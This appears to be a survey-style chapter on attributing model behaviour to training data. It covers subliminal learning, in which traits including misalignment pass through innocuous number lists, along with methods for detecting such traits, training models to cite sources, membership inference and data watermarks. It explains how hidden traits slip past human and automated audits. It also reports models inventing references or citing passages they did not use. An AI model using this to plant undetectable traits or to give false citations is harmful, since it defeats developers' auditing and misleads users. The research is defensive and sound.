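In the hardest known case, the data shows no sign of the behavior at all. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning when they described it in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) saying that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and they threw away any reply that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a student model, a fresh copy of the original, on the remaining lists, and it also began to prefer owls.

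Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 lists per animal in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. For one list, an owl-loving teacher continued the numbers 817, 53, 29, 751, 372 with 43, 19, 582, 291, 857. The effect also occurs with computer code and written-out reasoning, and the trait can be general misalignment instead of a favorite animal.

The trait passes on reliably only if teacher and student share a starting model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let θ be the student's starting weights and θ + d the teacher's, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. If J is the table of slopes showing how the outputs change with the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, one training step on those outputs moves the student by ηJᵀJd. Multiplying this step by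 d shows whether it points towards the teacher:

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, whatever the outputs are about, so a student that learns to imitate number lists also tends to move towards the weights that produce a preference for owls. If the student starts from a different model, its slopes are different and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this guarantee.

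A prompt does not change the teacher's weights, so the calculation does not directly cover their main experiment. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When the vector was removed from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students picked up almost none of the trait. The same vector affects number choices differently in another model, which helps explain why the trait does not transfer between different models.

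### Why reading the ranked documents fails

If an attribution method correctly ranked the lists that did most to create the love of owls, the investigator would still be looking at a page of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe point out that even a correct trace would leave the relation between data and behavior unclear.

Their experiments suggest that the numbers have no hidden meaning to discover. When they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the numbers had a meaningful connection to owls, the noise should have weakened the transfer. The transfer more likely depends on accidental quirks of the weights. It is also easy to break, since shuffling the numbers within a reply destroys it.

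Automated readers also fail. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used keyword search and GPT-4o to look for hidden preferences for pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom in data sets that carried them, and neither method detected any. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) reports somewhat better results on its own data sets. Human auditors identified the target behavior 21 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance, and a language model identified it 57 percent of the time.

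A record of which model wrote the lists would be more useful to the investigator than the lists themselves. She could question that model, the teacher, about its preferences, then retrain the student without the teacher's data to check whether the trait disappears.

### Attempts to trace the hidden trait

In 2026, several teams tried to recover the trait without relying on a human reader. Hadley and Gultepe looked at the gradients of the number lists in the original model. When they had biased the teacher by adding a vector to its activations, the average gradient pointed partly along that vector, clearly in Gemma and weakly in Llama. They found nothing when they had used a prompt instead. They also admit that they probably would not have recognized the signal without already having the right vector for comparison.

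Wang and colleagues average the original model's activations over a whole data set, add that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and see which preferences grow. This method predicted that the preference for pandas would rise from 13.4 to 25.8 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 30 percent. It also predicted that the preference for New York would rise from 75.8 to 83 percent, but fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4 percent. Even the good predictions make the method look more accurate than it is, because the team tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. They leave the search for individual examples to future work.

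In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for a readable prompt that accounts for the data. In the standard experiment, their method reliably recovered prompts that named the teacher's trait. Such a prompt gives the investigator an explanation, though only of the data set as a whole.

If she has several data sets from the same suspect teacher, she can use a method from Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They fine-tune the same model separately on each data set and compare the changes in the weights. The hidden trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills each task teaches should vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

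û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary between data sets. When the trait and the skills vary independently, this amounts to dividing each average by its variance. Suppose three data sets change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but dividing by the variances gives about 0.5 for the skill and 50 for the trait.

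Egan and colleagues tested this on one Qwen model and ten tasks, using nine tasks to find the direction and the tenth to check it. Removing the direction suppressed the animal preference without harming the model's performance. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals the trait to someone who does not know what to look for. But the method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so the investigator has to check what that direction does.

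Some traits may go undetected by all of these methods. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a trait tied to a particular word, such as "owl", is invisible before training, but that afterwards the student model gives that word an unusually high probability. A behavior carried by the body of the network and not tied to such a word went undetected in every audit the study ran on the finished model.

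It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens outside experiments. Blank and colleagues found no effect when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 97.9 percent of its replies under the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, but in only 0.9 percent under a different one. An investigator who tests a model with the wrong system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

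## Training a model to name its own sources

A developer could put source labels in the training text so that the model learns to produce them along with its answers, instead of leaving investigators to reconstruct the sources afterwards. A label might be a title or code for one document (a document identifier) or a tag for a whole data set.

Ordinary chat models also name sources when asked, but developers do not normally train them to link facts to documents, and the models often invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found that, depending on the model, between 10.2 and 98.4 percent of responses contained an invented reference. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time. *ResearchMath-14K*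 (2026) found that models from 2026 cite far more than models from 2025, and so produce more fake references per response when they have no web search. It conjectures that training with search tools taught these models to cite routinely, and that they continue to do so without the tools.

### Source-aware training

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, introduced the idea of teaching a model to cite its pretraining documents. They generated 100,000 short documents, each mixing facts about several invented people. One document, about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston, has the identifier bro-goo-aus-joh. Because the people do not exist and each fact appears in only one document, the correct identifier for a fact always refers to the document the model learned it from.

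The team continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the documents with their identifiers inserted. They then fine-tuned it on questions, each with an answer and an identifier. For a question z, an answer r and an identifier c, fine-tuning maximizes

log P(r | z) + log P(c | z, r)

which teaches the model to answer first and then give an identifier that fits both the question and the answer.

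The fine-tuning questions covered only half of the documents. The team tested the model on 20,000 questions about the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only in pretraining. This is the important test, because no developer could write practice questions for billions of documents.

The result depended on where the identifier was placed. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model could hardly cite the test documents. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8 percent of the test questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3 percent of those correct answers, so it got both right on about 42 percent of the questions.

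When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, which the model could not guess from the surnames in the questions, it still cited the right document for 39.8 percent of its correct answers.

The model also needed to see each document in several versions. Khalifa and colleagues made three versions of each by shuffling its sentences without rewording them. Copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

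Repeating the identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80 percent. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, the most. Another arrangement added fewer tokens by putting the identifier only at the end of each document, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This raised perplexity less, but it makes every cited answer longer. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) raises a similar concern about search models that output document identifiers, because their usual training does nothing explicit to preserve their ordinary language ability.

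### Real documents and reworded facts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on 392 million tokens of more realistic text from Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, and RepliQA, a set of invented documents written after the models' training had ended. They used titles as identifiers because a small model had memorized titles far better than number codes. Given a document, the small model ranked the right title first 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for the right code.

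Adding the title at the end of each passage or after each fact barely worked, because the model had mostly learned to link titles to exact text, and real questions rarely use a document's own wording. The team therefore had language models restate the facts in two kinds of practice text. One kind named a document and asked about its contents. The other combined facts from several documents and cited a title for each. Together they contained about seven times as many tokens as the original corpus.

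The table shows the percentage of correct citations for three versions of Qwen 2.5 with seven billion weights. All three were trained to cite in a final round of fine-tuning.

| Questions about | No labelled documents | Titles added to documents | Titles and restated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| RepliQA | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |

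The Wikipedia row shows how well a model can do by guessing. Wikipedia titles are usually just the subject's name, and the model had probably memorized many of them in its original pretraining.

Repeating the same labelled text more often did not help the model name the sources of its own answers. On RepliQA, the share of answers for which it could name the title fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent, even though the share of full documents for which it could do so rose from 27.0 to 74.6 percent. With restated facts, the shares were 54.2 percent for answers and 95.2 percent for full documents. Training on paraphrases without practice in using the titles also did worse than the full method.

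The restated facts also reduced the damage to the model's general language ability. After training on RepliQA alone, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 32.2 without titles, to 54.3 with titles, and to 26.5 with the restated facts. Most of the damage therefore came from training on such a narrow set of documents.

Even so, most of the citations were wrong. In one case the model gave a good explanation of why online communities decline as they grow, but cited an article about the far right in Canada. In another, it answered a question about Boston's digital divide and cited the document "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which did not support the answer. Huang and colleagues let the model output only titles that exist in the corpus, so it could not invent a document, but a wrong citation is harder to spot when the title is real and its subject is plausible.

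### DebugLM: labels for whole data sets

In *DEBUGLM* (March 2026), Mo, Liu and colleagues label data sets instead of documents. They argue that complex behavior usually comes from many examples together, and that developers typically fix a fault by removing or reweighting a whole source.

Each data set gets a tag, which is a single new token in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on every example in two forms. The plain form is just the question and answer, while the debug form has a special marker before the question and the tag after the answer. The total loss is

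L = L_plain + β · L_debug

where β sets how much the debug examples count. Users see ordinary replies, and a developer who puts the marker before a prompt also gets a tag.

The team trained the eight-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 in two stages. Instruction tuning used data sets on invented authors (TOFU), medical consultations (ChatDoctor), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and unsafe requests (BeaverTails). Reinforcement learning used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The pretraining data had no tags, so a tag cannot identify anything the model learned from it.

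Mo and colleagues measured how often each method named the right data set for new questions from the same five sources. The table gives each method's average percentage across the five sources.

| Method | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Embedding search | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Separate one-billion-weight classifier | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| DebugLM | 95.9 | 95.7 |

DebugLM's tags were about 96 percent accurate, but the separate classifier did slightly better by reading only the finished reply. The classifier has no access to what influenced the model, and can succeed just by recognizing that a reply reads like a medical consultation. DebugLM's tags may also be guesses based on how the reply reads.

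Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect something deeper, because the tags stayed accurate when the model could answer only with a letter, while the outside methods failed. However, DebugLM still had the question as input, whereas the outside methods had only the letter.

The model also gave the right tag for every question in a newly written set about TOFU's invented authors. This was an easy test, since none of the other four data sets is about invented authors. In the example the team prints, the new question still contains the author's name.

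DebugLM also beat the other methods with finer labels, when the team replaced the TOFU tag with 199 author tags and the BeaverTails tag with tags for 14 categories of harm. For answers that drew on two sources, it named both more than 99 percent of the time, but the scoring was generous. The team sampled ten replies and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them, whatever other tags appeared. When they made the sampling nearly deterministic, Llama's score fell to 82.1 percent. A developer with access to the model's internals can read the probability of every tag directly, without repeated sampling.

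Developers can use a tag to identify which data set to inspect, filter or remove. They can also use tags to block a source without retraining. To allow this, the team included training examples with both the marker and a tag before the question. The model learned to refuse when the question belonged to the tagged data set and to answer otherwise. It refused nearly all questions from the blocked data set and almost none from the others. If an investigator traced reckless medical advice to ChatDoctor, the developer could block that source the same day. However, the block would also stop good medical answers, and whatever the model had learned from ChatDoctor would remain in the weights.

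The trained models' scores fell on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 70.1 to 68.7 percent for Qwen and from 58.6 to 52.1 percent for Llama. On this test, Mo and colleagues compared the trained models only with the original ones, so the drop may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the tags. The marker also slightly changes the reply, so an investigator gets a tag for a new reply, not for the one a user complained about.

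### Prototype language models

Another approach changes the model's design so that each prediction passes through parts that someone can inspect. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a design called PRISM.

Let z be a language model's internal state just before it predicts a token. An ordinary model multiplies z by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. PRISM first compares z with a bank of learned vectors called prototypes and keeps only the most similar ones, 32 out of 16,384 in one of its largest versions. It then writes z as a weighted sum of those prototypes plus a remainder r:

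z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_k p_k + r

scores = Wz = a₁(Wp₁) + a₂(Wp₂) + … + a_k(Wp_k) + Wr

Here p is a prototype and a is its nonnegative weight. Each token's score is therefore a sum of contributions from the prototypes, and anyone can see which prototypes raised it.

Training also pulls the prototypes towards internal states the model produces on real training text, so an investigator can list the training passages that activate a prototype most strongly. For example, one prototype favors the words "imaging", "scanning" and "scans", and passages about computed tomography and magnetic resonance activate it.

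These passages are a group of similar contexts, and the trace does not single out one document. For the "9 °C" in the ostrelline reply, PRISM might show a prototype for storage temperatures, with passages about vaccines, cheese and paint. That would help explain why the model wrote a temperature there, but the manufacturer still would not know whether the number came from the manual. Ley and colleagues leave the task of attributing outputs to whole documents for future work.

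The team trained models with up to 1.6 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens. After 10 billion tokens from one corpus, the largest model averaged 48.95 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 48.89 percent for an ordinary model. When trained on another corpus, it scored 47.32 percent, compared with 49.67 percent for the ordinary model.

PRISM also scores influence on new outputs about 500 times faster than EK-FAC, the approximate influence function from the Anthropic study. Each training token activates only a few prototypes, so the team can store a short record for each token. They checked the scores against EK-FAC's rankings but not against retraining, so the scores' accuracy is still uncertain.

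Developers can more easily test whether a prototype affects the output, because they can turn it down and see what changes. When the team suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content, the average score for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale of 0 to 2, and text quality stayed about the same.

Some of the calculation still bypasses the prototypes. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing that part raised the loss from 1.25 to about 1.89, while removing the prototypes raised it to more than 9. The prototypes also sit only at the last step, so the trace does not show why the earlier layers activated them. PRISM works best when a developer uses it from the start of training. Prototypes added to a finished model stayed much further from real training text, so the method offers little help with models already in use.

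### Citations in retrieval systems

Many chat products cite web pages, but those citations usually come from retrieval. The system searches for pages when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. If a chatbot had found the ostrelline manual online and linked to it, the link would not show whether the developer had trained the model on the manual.

Retrieval often gives better answers than a model's memory. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, a retrieval system with good search results answered 62.2 percent of RepliQA questions correctly, while their model answered 31.9 percent correctly from memory. With mostly poor search results, the retrieval system answered 19.8 percent correctly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that retrieval does not eliminate false references either.

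A model may cite a real page that supports its answer without having used that page to produce it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by taking a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one in the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

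Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the testable claims came from memory. The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For one Qwen model, it rose from 4.6 percent when the date was off by 2 to 5 years to 16.3 percent when it was off by 120 to 200 years. In the four larger models, at least 89 percent of the claims from memory still had a citation.

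The usual check is to have another model judge whether the cited page supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that this check did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with what it has written. In ordinary use, such claims are hard to identify because the page does support them. But in the experiment, the checker also missed plain contradictions. For one model, none of the 35 claims from memory matched the altered date in the passages, yet the checker rated those claims as better supported than the others.

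### Checking a stated source

When a model cites a source it learned in training, it generates the citation like any other output, so the citation can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that a title from their model, Qwen, is evidence both of where the model learned a fact and of whether the document supports it. But Qwen had probably been trained on much of Wikipedia before they added any titles, so it could have learned a fact from an unlabelled page and cited a labelled one.

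Changing the training document is the equivalent of changing the retrieved passage. An investigator could write two versions of the ostrelline manual under the same identifier, one giving 9 °C and the other 14 °C, and train a copy of the model on each. If both copies cite the manual but only one gives the temperature in the version it was trained on, the citation is unreliable. None of the four teams retrained a model to test whether its stated source had caused the answer, although Ley and colleagues call retraining studies an important next step.

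Easier checks can still expose many false citations. The investigator can confirm that the cited document is in the corpus, read it to see whether it contains the fact, and search for other documents that contain it too. She can then compare the citation with an influence estimate made after training. The anti-documents that Li and colleagues wrote for *DataDignity* would also help, since a model that cites an article without the fact is probably choosing its sources by topic. With DebugLM, she could ask questions unrelated to any tagged data set and count how often the model gives a tag anyway. Mo and colleagues do not report this false positive rate.

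She also needs to know which sources the developer labelled. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. If the manual had no label, the model could not cite it and might cite a Wikipedia article on solvents instead. The missing citation would not show that the developer had left the manual out of training. The manufacturer would need other evidence of whether the manual was used, such as a data watermark, which is a hidden mark placed in the manual before publication.

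Accuracy seems to fall as the corpus grows. When Huang and colleagues trained on RepliQA's 7,182 documents alone, 46.7 percent of the citations were correct. That fell to 24.4 percent on the same kind of questions when they trained on the full corpus, which has 44 times as many tokens. The comparison is not exact, because their experiments on RepliQA alone used up to 16 times as much generated text as original text. Nobody in these studies labelled a corpus of trillions of tokens, and Mo and colleagues say it is an open question whether their tags would work for millions of overlapping sources.

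Accuracy also falls as the wording becomes less like the source's. On RepliQA, the best version of Huang and colleagues' model named the right title for 95.2 percent of complete documents and 72.8 percent of excerpts. Given only a question and the reference answer, it was right 66.4 percent of the time.

The effect of later fine-tuning is the least studied. DebugLM's tags for the instruction-tuning data were still 85 to 99 percent accurate after reinforcement learning, but that stage also trained the model to produce tags. None of the teams tested what happens when a customer continues training on unlabelled data. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately fine-tune a model to give false tags. Before relying on a citation from a modified model, the investigator should ask it questions whose sources she already knows and check how many sources it still names correctly.

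## Proving a document was used when the training data is secret

The ostrelline manufacturer may never see the developer's training records, but it can test the model, because training on a text makes that text slightly easier for the model to predict. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented early tests of whether a record was in the training data, for models that sort records into categories. With large language models, such tests rarely work for a single document. An owner who hides a random mark in many documents before publishing them has a much better chance of showing that they were used.

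### Membership tests

The simplest membership test averages the log probabilities that the model gives to a document's tokens, and flags the document as training data if the average is above a cutoff. But some texts are easy for any model to predict. A page of standard first-aid advice may score higher than the ostrelline manual even if the model trained on the manual and not on that page.

Several tests try to correct for this. Min-K% looks only at the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20 percent, because an unfamiliar text should contain some that the model finds very improbable. Min-K%++ first rescales each token's log probability:

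z = (log p − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all the tokens the model could have produced at that point. Another approach subtracts the score from a reference model that did not train on the document:

reference score = average log p (suspect model) − average log p (reference model)

Most of the document's difficulty then cancels out, provided that the two models are otherwise very similar.

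### Old text against new

To measure how well a test works, researchers need texts that the model trained on and texts that it didn't. Many early studies compared articles from before the model's data cutoff with newer ones. A test can separate these two groups by their dates and subjects, without detecting any effect of training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, illustrate the problem with articles from before 2017 and articles about events in early 2023. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, note that on several published benchmarks, simple classifiers that never queried the model beat the best membership tests.

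Membership tests can work on short training runs. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a model with 410 million weights on texts from three sources, and kept other texts from the same sources out of training for comparison. When the run included 500 million tokens of other text, the membership test Min-K%++ ranked a used document above an unused one 72 to 85 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85). With 5 billion tokens of other text, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, little better than guessing. Olmo 3's pretraining was more than a thousand times as long as that second run.

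### The latest figures

In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues published a test that avoids the problem of comparing old text with new. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the one-billion-weight Olmo 2. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. Nearly all the documents were real text. The reference model came from the Allen Institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from these additions.

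The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair added to the training data once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2 percent more likely, on average, relative to its partner's tokens. The added document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. Training therefore leaves a trace, but it is small compared with the variation between documents.

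| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 | Not reported |
| The same model before this stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The original run | 0.77 | 13 |

Even with the original run as the reference, which no outsider would normally have, the test detected only 3.8 percent of used documents at a false positive rate of 1 percent. If the developer had used one in 500 of the documents tested, more than 99 percent of those flagged would be false positives. A score that allows for noise in each document detected 8.8 percent. Repetition made a much larger difference, as the test detected 6 percent of scientific papers that the model was trained on once and about 79 percent of those it was trained on eight times.

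The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting use, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. The manufacturer might get a clear answer about a dozen manuals even if it could not get one about a single manual. It would need a good reference model and, for each manual, a similar unused document. Poorly matched documents can cause false positives. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with unused posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9 percent of trials. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made all such papers more predictable.

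### Why the false positive rate is unknown

To find the false positive rate for the ostrelline manual, an investigator would have to know how the model would have scored the manual if it had not been trained on it. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot learn this about a commercial model, because she does not know the rest of the training data and cannot afford to retrain the model.

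Unpublished drafts have the same author and subject as the published document, but they are a flawed substitute for unused documents because publishing a text changes what other people write. If a trade newsletter reprinted the published manual and the developer trained only on the newsletter, the model would still predict the published version better than the draft. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag unused records that resemble a training record. A developer accused of using the manual could challenge the result on those grounds.

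### Hiding a random mark

A data watermark solves this problem by giving the owner a set of alternatives that she controls. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a method in which the owner chooses one mark at random from many possible ones and adds it to her documents before publishing them. Her choice of mark has no effect on a model that never trained on the marked text.

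Suppose the manufacturer generates 1,000 random strings of 20 characters. It draws one by lot, puts it in every manual and data sheet it publishes, and deposits the full list and the result of the draw with a notary. Later, it measures the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on marked text, the published string is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places. The probability of first place is therefore

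p = 1 / 1,000 = 0.001

In general, the probability of ranking k-th or better among N strings is at most k/N, so third place would give p = 0.003. Zhang and colleagues prove this by holding the model fixed and treating only the owner's draw as random. At most k of the N strings can rank in the top k, and the owner drew one of the N at random. The proof requires no knowledge of the training data. It also holds if some strings are easier for the model than others, because an easy string is no more likely to be drawn.

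The guarantee fails if the manufacturer picks the string by hand or prepares several lists and reports only the best result. Testing many models also raises the risk of a false accusation, just as trying many attribution methods does.

If the mark ranks first, that is strong evidence that the model trained on text carrying it. The developer may have got that text from a reprint in the newsletter, which could also carry the mark, rather than from the manufacturer. The result also doesn't show whether the manual influenced the disputed paragraph, because the model could have learned the mark from the manual and the storage advice from 400 similar manuals. A low rank proves little, because a model can train on a mark without learning it.

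Models usually need many repetitions to learn a random string. Wei and colleagues looked for random-looking codes that already occurred in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. They could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times. In their experiments on small models, longer strings were easier to detect, but adding a string to more than about 200 documents helped little. The strings became harder to detect as the training data grew, unless the model grew too.

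The manufacturer cannot use this method for its current complaint, because the existing manual has no mark. It could mark future editions, but one copy of one manual would probably not be enough.

### Marked rephrasings: STAMP

Random strings look out of place in a document, so later designs hide the mark in ordinary language. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model rephrase each document several times. Each version uses a different secret key that nudges the choice of words, a technique borrowed from output watermarks. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest private. To test a model, she calculates for each document

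d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

Training on the public version should lower the model's perplexity on it and make d negative. A paired t-test then checks whether the average d across all documents is below zero.

Rastogi and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia, a model with one billion weights, on 6.7 billion tokens that included marked versions of four AI test sets. Each test set appeared once and made up less than 0.001 percent of the data. The STAMP test gave p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007, while ordinary membership tests did no better than chance on the same data. STAMP needs token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots do not provide.

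Those p-values may be too low. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) ran STAMP with 1,000 random sets of keys on models that had never trained on the marked text. At a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent, the actual rate reached 15.8 percent. A public key may happen to favor words to which the model already gives high probability. If all the documents share that key, the t-test treats this coincidence as independent evidence from each document. Giving every document its own keys, which STAMP allows, might reduce the problem.

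### Paraphrases chosen by a scoring model: SPECTRA

Shetty and colleagues designed SPECTRA to work without control over how the paraphrasing model chooses its words. A large model writes ten paraphrases of each document, and a separate scoring model gives each one a Min-K%++ score. The document's owner publishes a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's. To test a suspect model, the owner divides the published paraphrase's score by the original's under both the suspect model and the scoring model, and checks whether the two ratios differ.

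The team tested SPECTRA on the 410-million-weight model after it had trained on 5 billion tokens. They reported that each marked data set made up less than 0.001 percent of the training data, but their token counts imply 0.001 to 0.003 percent. The p-values ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹² down to 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. The test needs token probabilities.

However, SPECTRA also gave low p-values for three of the four data sets before the same model had trained on any of the marked text. The four p-values were 0.02, 0.02, 0.003 and 0.59, so the usual 5 percent cutoff would have led to three false accusations. The team avoided this by setting the cutoff at 0.0001. The underlying problem is that the test assumes two different models will have the same average ratio if neither trained on the marked text. No random draw guarantees that, so the p-value does not give the false positive rate.

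### Invented facts

A mark can also be made-up knowledge. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented a dish called Heritage Pie. They drew its country and ingredients at random from lists, and got Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model then wrote many different documents about the pie. To test whether another model had been trained on these documents, they compared its loss on the chosen facts with its loss on 1,000 other random combinations.

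A 160-million-weight model trained from scratch on 100 million tokens learned the facts from 256 marked documents well enough to give a statistically significant result. Those documents made up less than 0.1 percent of its training data. In a larger test, the team continued pretraining the seven-billion-weight Olmo on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 marked documents, about 0.5 percent of the total. The model's loss on the chosen facts was 5.4 standard deviations below its average loss on the other combinations.

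An investigator can also run this test through an ordinary chat window by asking about the pie. After some fine-tuning, the Olmo model named the right country or ingredient 76.5 percent of the time, far more often than chance. The manufacturer could invent a harmless detail for a safety manual, such as the history of a training center, since a false temperature would be unsafe.

### Secret word pairs

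Huang and colleagues also need only chat access, and they prove a limit on the false positive rate much as in the rank test. They draw 250 secret pairs of common words at random and lightly edit the documents so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then collect 20,000 replies from the suspect model and check whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs, which should not happen if the model never trained on the edited text.

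The team fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion weights on marked test questions and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5 percent level. When they diluted the marked questions with other text, the typical result was still significant for all four models with marked questions making up 3.3 percent of the fine-tuning tokens, but only for the two largest at 0.7 percent. They have not tested the method in pretraining.

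### The simulated canaries of June 2026

A canary is text planted so that it can be detected later. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five types, including rare words, unusual claims and distinctive code comments. It reports an AUC of 0.864 even when all the marked text is paraphrased, which would be remarkable for a real language model.

But Weinberg did not train one. All 36,000 trials are random draws from a simulator. Each trial compares 30 simulated log probabilities for canaries with 30 for control texts. If the trial represents a model trained on canaries, the simulator raises the average canary value by

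shift = 0.022 log₁₀(1 + 1000r) + 0.012 log₁₀(1 + 100m) + 0.025s + 2Δ

where r and m describe how much of the data carries canaries, s depends on the size of the model, and Δ depends on the type of canary.

The last two terms do not depend on whether there are any canaries. With r and m set to zero, the average shift is still about 0.037, enough for an AUC of about 0.74. Most of the apparent success therefore comes from the formula's assumptions. The simulator also has no training data, no weights and no forgetting, so it cannot show whether a canary would survive paraphrasing in real pretraining. Weinberg says the main next step is to test real models.

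### Comparing the designs

| Design | Model | Share of training data marked | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | BLOOM, 176 billion weights | At least 90 occurrences | Token probabilities | Detected reliably |
| STAMP | Pythia, 1 billion | Under 0.001% per data set | Token probabilities | p from 0.0007 to 0.000007, probably too low |
| SPECTRA | Pythia, 410 million | 0.001 to 0.003% per data set | Token probabilities | p below 10⁻¹¹, but no guaranteed false positive rate |
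| Invented facts | Olmo, 7 billion | About 0.5% | Chat, or token probabilities | 76.5% of answers correct |
| Word pairs | Four models, 2 to 9 billion | 0.7 to 100% of fine-tuning data | Chat | Detected in 58 of 60 undiluted runs |
| SIGIL | None | Simulated | Token probabilities | AUC of 0.892 in simulation |

### What removes a mark

Developers usually delete repeated text before training, which can remove any mark that has to appear many times. Cui and colleagues ran common deduplication filters on 10 million tokens of marked data. Random strings of ten characters survived because they were too short for the filters to detect. A filter for exact repeats removed about half of the copies of a 100-token passage. The documents containing invented facts about Heritage Pie all survived because each was worded differently. The team also built a filter for phrases that are both frequent and hard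 to predict, which could detect the random strings and the repeated passages but not the invented facts.

Light editing weakens marks in the wording but doesn't always remove them. Huang and colleagues deleted a fifth of the words in a marked set of science questions before fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on it. STAMP's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.033, while the p-value for word pairs stayed near one in a million. Replacing a fifth of the words with synonyms raised the word-pair p-value to 0.0013.

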